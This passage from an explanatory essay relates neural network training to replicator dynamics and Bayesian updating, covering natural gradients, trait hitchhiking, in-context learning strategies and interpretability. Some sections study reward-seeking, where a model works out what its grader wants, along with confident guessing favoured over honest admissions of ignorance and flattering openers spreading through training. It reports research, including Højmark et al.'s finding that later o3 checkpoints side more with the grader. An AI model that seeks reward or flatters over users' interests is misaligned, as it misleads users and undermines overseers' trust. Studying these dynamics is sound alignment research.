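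The replicator equation also has a continuous version, in which the logarithm of a type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. Harper notes that this is a *natural* gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not by how far it moves the scores. Using the natural gradient for the mixture removes the factor *w*ᵢ from the step. A score then moves in proportion to profit per unit of wealth, so a tiny component is no longer at a disadvantage. But a component's fitness is *p*ᵢ ÷ price, which depends on the other weights, so the predictors at 0.3 and 0.6 would still share the weight.

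### When reward takes the place of accuracy

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. Suppose the system chooses among fixed behaviours with probabilities given by a softmax of their scores. An ordinary gradient step on the expected reward adds

step size × current share × (reward − average reward)

to a behaviour's score. A natural gradient step leaves out the current share, which gives the continuous replicator equation with reward as fitness. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, credit Börgers and Sarin, and Sato and Crutchfield, with bringing the equation from biology to trial-and-error learning.

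Suppose one behaviour earns 0.1 more than its only rival but starts with a share of one thousandth. With a step size of 1 and average rewards, its share reaches a half after 69 natural-gradient steps or about 5,060 ordinary ones. With more than two behaviours, the extra factor in the ordinary gradient can favour a common behaviour over a better one. For example, suppose the most common behaviour earns 0.5, a second earns 0.6 and has a share of 9 per cent, and a third earns 1 and has a share of 0.1 per cent. The ordinary gradient at first raises the second behaviour's score about 17 times as fast as the third's, whereas the natural gradient raises the third's more than five times as fast as the second's.

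Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" and uses it to study how a language model's earlier training affects the outcome of reinforcement learning. If behaviours that are already common grow fastest, each behaviour's initial share matters much more than a prior does in Bayesian updating.

Real training is also random, because a system learns only from the actions it happens to try. A behaviour with a share of one in a thousand has only a 1.6 per cent chance of appearing in 16 attempts at a task. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi point out that the replicator equation, as a model of reinforcement learning, averages out this randomness. A rare behaviour can therefore disappear in an actual run even if the equation predicts that it will win.

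Accuracy matters here only as far as the reward depends on it. If each behaviour is a forecast and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, a natural gradient step of size 1 is exactly Bayes' rule. Suppose instead that a grader gives an average reward of 0.6 for a confident guess and 0.4 for an honest admission of ignorance. If the two behaviours start with equal shares, the confident guess has a 98 per cent share after 20 such steps, whether or not it is usually right.

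Some rewards can't be read as a measure of accuracy. If one action earns more than another whatever happens, the forecast matching it would have to give every outcome a higher probability than the forecast matching the other action. That is impossible, because each forecast's probabilities must add up to one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, for an agent with two actions, the usual replicator equation for games can be read as Bayesian updating in this way only if neither action dominates the other, or the two always earn the same.

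### Traits that spread with reward

Selection acts on whole behaviours, so an unrewarded trait can spread if it often occurs alongside a rewarded one. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and only correct answers are rewarded. By chance, 60 per cent of the correct answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones open with a compliment. Under the replicator equation, training removes the wrong answers but leaves the proportions among the correct ones unchanged. The share of all answers that open with a compliment therefore rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

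The Price equation, also from biology, gives the speed of this change. With a natural gradient, a trait's average level initially rises at a rate equal to the covariance between the trait and the reward, which here is 0.05 per unit of step size. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a policy that stores a separate probability for each of a finite set of actions. The paper uses GRPO to train the policy, a method that samples several answers to a prompt and compares their rewards. Each action had a fixed trait, and the researchers varied the trait's correlation with the action's quality while keeping the reward function the same. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with reward and rarer when they correlated negatively. The researchers then applied the equation to small language models, using traits of both their outputs and their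 internal activity.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which lets researchers test arguments about misaligned traits that had been mostly qualitative. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework against several kinds of reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments.

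One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader wants and does that. If training consists of 1,000 rounds spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a habit that suits only one kind is practiced in 10 rounds, while reward-seeking could be practiced in all 1,000. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could start with a very small share and still dominate if training was diverse enough. On a log-log plot of starting share against diversity, the boundary of the region where it dominated was close to a straight line, so each tenfold cut in the starting share required multiplying the diversity by roughly the same factor.

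Good behaviour can't show whether a real model seeks reward, because a model that wants to help its users will often do the same things. For example, a model that learns its grader prefers one style of code might adopt that style to please the grader, or because it has inferred that users prefer it too. To separate these motives, Højmark and colleagues, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), trained models on artificial documents which stated that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another.

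They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, as one would expect if the training had selected for reward-seeking. But the result doesn't show whether training gave more influence to a strategy the model already had or created a new one.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original finding, but reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce a measurable shift. If the toy model is right, the difference might come from how varied the training was or how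 common reward-seeking was at the start, but neither experiment isolates these causes.

### A network that moves between two predictors

The closest match with Bayesian weights comes from small transformers trained to predict sequences. Transformers are the type of network used in most language models. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied in-context learning, in which a network uses examples in its input to work out a task without changing its parameters.

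In one of their three settings, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one urn in a fixed collection, and the network predicts the type of the next ball. A *memorising* Bayesian predictor uses the contents of every urn in the collection and the draws so far to infer which urn the balls came from. A *generalising* Bayesian predictor estimates the urn's proportions from the draws so far, without using the collection. With two types, red and blue, it would give red a probability of (red balls so far + 1) ÷ (balls so far + 2).

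The memoriser does better on urns from the collection because choosing from a finite list adds only a limited loss, while the generaliser's loss from estimating unknown proportions keeps growing. The generaliser does well on new urns, but the memoriser is still choosing from a list that doesn't include them.

The transformers soon behaved like the memoriser when the collection was small, and they behaved like the generaliser when it was large. With medium-sized collections, they resembled the generaliser first and the memoriser later, so they *lost* the ability to handle new urns as training went on. The other two settings, fitting straight-line relationships and classifying items, produced the same pattern.

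Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the network's forecast as a weighted average of the two predictors. The log of the memoriser's weight divided by the generaliser's is

γ × *N*^(1 − α) × (generaliser's average loss − memoriser's average loss) − complexity penalty

where *N* is the number of training steps. The penalty plays the part of a starting share, and it grows with the amount of code and data needed to describe the memoriser. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated that amount with ordinary file compression. The generaliser is simpler, so it starts out rich, and the memoriser overtakes it by forecasting the training data better.

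The model has only three free parameters in each setting: γ, α and one that controls the penalty. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted these to forecasts from 11 training runs, then compared the fitted model with the networks under other conditions too. They repeated this for 72 combinations of setting, network size, input length and task dimension.

| Setting | Average match with the networks' forecasts | Correlation of the memoriser's weight with how closely the network resembled it |
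|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |
| Straight-line relationships | 0.97 (R²) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |

Under Bayes' rule, the evidence would grow in proportion to *N*, but in this formula it grows more slowly because α is above zero. Suppose α is 0.5, the penalty is 100 log units, and the evidence for the memoriser after 10,000 steps is 50. The evidence equals the penalty after 40,000 steps, whereas a Bayesian with the same evidence at step 10,000 would need only 20,000. Doubling the penalty to 200 raises these figures to 160,000 and 40,000. The slower growth explains why the time before memorisation grew faster than the number of urns, as Wurgaft and colleagues had predicted. The last two changes they observed came later than the formula implied.

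Wider networks switched to memorising sooner, which the model captured with a lower complexity penalty. The starting shares therefore depend partly on the network's design.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can also move from simple to complex strategies. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and placed at random in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then took a fixed route towards the top left that passed through the cheese where possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each stage, its shortfall in reward shrank and its estimated complexity rose.

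Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the transformers' outputs without looking at their parameters. Their results show that the networks behaved as if two predictors were competing, but they need not contain two separate parts. The method relied on tasks with two obvious candidate predictors, and it predicted outputs only for sequences like those seen in training.

### Rivals that share parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network and found competing components that depended on each other. They trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each input showed two labeled characters, followed by a third for the network to label. One of the two labeled characters always belonged to the same class as the third.

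The network could copy the label of the matching example, which is in-context learning, or it could remember from training which label went with the character and look for that label in the input. To find out which strategy determined the answer, Singh and colleagues swapped the labels of the two examples. A network that copied gave the swapped label, and one that relied on memory gave the label from training. Copying dominated at first. The two strategies coexisted between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, after which memory dominated.

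The change happened almost entirely in the first layer. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer at earlier points in training with its final version, the network behaved much the same, except during an initial period. Both strategies used the second layer to find a label and copy it to the output, so they cooperated in building it. They competed for the first layer because each needed it to do something different.

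Copying even depended on the competing memory strategy to develop. On data that only copying could solve, the network barely learned for a long time. It learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it a finished second layer from the ordinary run, where memory had won. They also tried second layers taken at different points in the training of a network on data that only memory could solve. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training helped copying develop, but earlier and later ones didn't. Once the memory strategy had fully formed, copying never appeared, even on data that allowed it.

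This can't happen in a betting pool, where no bettor makes another's forecasts better by being present.

Singh and colleagues reproduced the main effects with equations in which each strategy is a product of several parts. If a strategy's strength is *a* × *b* × *c*, the gradient on *a* contains the factor *b* × *c*. When *b* and *c* are both 0.1, that factor is 0.01, so *a* at first learns a hundred times more slowly than if both were 1. A rival strategy that also uses *b* and *c* will increase them, which makes *a* learn faster. In the simulation, a separate penalty for having both strategies at once and a small permanent disadvantage for copying later drove *a* back to zero.

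The equations also suggested that copying, the faster strategy, should win if its permanent disadvantage were removed. Copying was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different drawings of the same character. When Singh and colleagues made the matching example identical to the character in question, copying persisted, both in the small network and in a larger one with 12 layers.

### Components without budgets

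The competitors in a network also change as they compete. The discussion post *Puria's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes a motivation, which training can make more influential, from the skill with which a model acts on it. Rewarding a behaviour increases both the motivation's influence and the model's skill. A predictor in a betting pool may learn from outcomes too, but winning money doesn't improve its forecasts. In a network, a strategy that is slightly ahead gets more practice, which may make its lead permanent even if a rival would have been better with the same practice.

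Training can also strengthen competitors related to the intended one. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a preference from a teacher's outputs, even when those outputs don't mention it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares teachers that preferred red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion. Early in training, the students' preferences for related colours rose together. Differences appeared later, and in one case red and scarlet gained more than vermilion, the colour the teacher preferred, until the end of training.

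A mixture's weights add up to one, but the strengths of a network's parts have no such limit. A transformer adds its parts' outputs before a final softmax turns the total into probabilities. Suppose each of two parts, on its own, would give odds of two to one for heads. Two bettors with those odds would set a price of 2/3 in a betting pool. In the network, adding the two outputs multiplies the odds, giving four to one, or a probability of 4/5. Both parts can become stronger at the same time, and if the combined forecast becomes too extreme, training may weaken them both even though each is right on its own.

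One could instead measure a part's influence by how much the AI's actions would change without it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* does this for "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside an AI that affect its actions. It predicts which patterns will become influential from their starting likelihood and how far the behaviour they cause leads to their selection, and compares this with Bayesian updating. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that this vocabulary might suit language models better because it is closer to how training shapes them.

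Influence of this kind still isn't a share of a total. If an action requires two patterns, removing either one prevents it, so each is fully responsible. If either pattern would be enough, removing just one changes nothing, so neither seems to have any influence.

How to divide a network into parts is also an unsolved problem, as Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) say in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They propose splitting the parameters into components that are as simple as possible and add up to the original network, with only a few needed for any given input. A different split could produce different competitors with different histories.

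Some evidence suggests that networks are more neatly organised than researchers had assumed. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B. About 90 per cent seemed to have one main function, and only 2 to 4 per cent looked like arbitrary mixtures. But having one main function doesn't make a neuron a predictor. A neuron that responds to pictures of dogs, for example, doesn't assign a probability to the next outcome, so it has no log loss of its own. Whether training strengthens it depends on how the rest of the network uses its output.
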